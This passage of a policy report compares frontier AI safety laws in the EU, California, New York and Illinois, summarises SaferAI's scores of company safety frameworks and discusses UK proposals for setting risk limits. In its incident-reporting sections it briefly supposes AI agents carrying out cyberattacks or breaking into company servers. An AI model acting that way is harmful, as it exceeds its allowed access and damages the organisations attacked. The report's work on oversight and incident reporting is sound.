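These powers are strong, but the EU has few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the code had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Benifei urged the office to use its powers more actively.

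### Three state laws

California's SB 53 takes a lighter approach, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
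| Main duties apply to | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Must publish | A safety framework | A safety framework | A safety framework |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. A developer whose own agents carry out a cyberattack could face both deadlines, as well as a five-day deadline in the EU. A developer that operates in all three places will probably prepare for the shortest deadline.

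Fines go up to $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in under half an hour, so a fine alone is unlikely to change a release decision, though the publicity might have more effect.

California requires a developer's framework to cover its internal use of models, which is where the EU's reporting rules are weakest. But the developer largely decides how to assess its models and what risks to accept. It can also be fined for violating its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a company can clearly break a promise to pause at a score of 60 percent but can hardly break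 a statement that it "may consider" pausing. Vague frameworks would also leave Illinois's auditors with little to check.

### How outside scorers rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each criterion, they gave every framework a score, quoted the framework and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

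The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

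The overall ceiling is the average of the four area ceilings, so the areas seem to count equally. The ceiling shows that a company could triple the median score using only commitments its competitors have already made. Governance has the largest gap, probably because companies can copy governance practices from other industries without waiting for new research. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

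All twelve company frameworks scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, mostly because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on plans to find previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues want developers to keep monitoring whether safeguards work, because attackers' tools can improve even when a model's abilities stay the same.

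SaferAI's criteria come from a scheme by Campos and colleagues, and several of the same people wrote both. A company that manages risk differently from the scheme may therefore score lower than it deserves. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

#### Agreement with established practice

The EU code and SaferAI's criteria follow much the same steps as international risk-management standards: identify the risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and treat those that aren't. Company frameworks increasingly cover the same steps and many of the same dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They differ most from risk management in older industries in that they set no explicit risk tolerance and have little independent oversight.

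The code addresses the second gap better than the first. One arrangement it accepts is to have an executive who monitors risk but isn't responsible for research or products. It also requires companies to log and explain every change to their frameworks, which would make quietly weakened commitments easier to spot.

#### Commitments and conduct

These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, but don't show whether they kept those promises. Anthropic had the highest score in December 2025 while its biological filters were missing from some of its platforms, a gap no one could have found by reading its framework. A company can also behave better than its framework requires, as OpenAI may have done when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results.

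A change in a score can also mislead. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped a firm commitment but began publishing detailed risk reports. The company's score could fall or rise as a result, depending on whether the scorer gives more weight to commitments or to disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies on 33 indicators in six areas, so it covers more of what they do than a score of their frameworks alone. But Stelling and colleagues point out that this breadth leaves less room for detail on any one framework. Both kinds of score are most useful for comparing companies and finding specific gaps, and neither measures how much risk a company has removed.

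### Who should set the limits and check them

The UK has no legislation on frontier AI safety. On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* concluded that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of legal powers to examine models, independently verify companies' claims, and halt a deployment.

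The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, but it relies on companies' cooperation. The committee points out that this arrangement doesn't guarantee the institute access to models before release, or that anything will be done when it disagrees with a company about safety. Britain has a respected team of testers but no power to enforce, whereas the EU has strong powers and a small staff.

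On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* that the committee's report had already set out many of the principles the Prime Minister picked up that day. The principle is a start, but regulators would need to know how likely a loss of control can be before a company has to stop. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Parliament's reach, which is partly why the committee wants an international convention.

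*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, gives the best case for letting companies choose their methods. Companies have much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could entrench practices that don't work. The study therefore favours trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. New evidence can then inform stricter rules. One of the writers now works for Anthropic and an adviser now works for OpenAI, but recent experience supports the argument. OpenAI has already retired both tests for its High threshold in cybersecurity. If a law had named those tests, developers would still have to run them even though they no longer distinguish between models.

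This is a good reason to leave methods flexible, but a much weaker reason to let companies set their own limits, because how much risk society should accept isn't a technical question. A legislature could set a tolerance and let developers argue that they meet it, using any methods they can defend.

AI risk estimates are so uncertain that a developer and a regulator could look at the same analysis and disagree about whether it met the limit. A law would therefore have to specify who bears the burden of that uncertainty. Even then, the result would depend on how well the regulator could check the estimate, and *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

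Incident reporting needs far less scientific agreement. Investigators can usually establish whether an AI agent broke into a company's servers without settling how likely it was to do so. The Carnegie study recommends that California ensure its government receives enough information about serious incidents, and the Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting among Britain's gaps. Governments can close these reporting gaps before anyone agrees on a risk tolerance, and the reports would help them set one.
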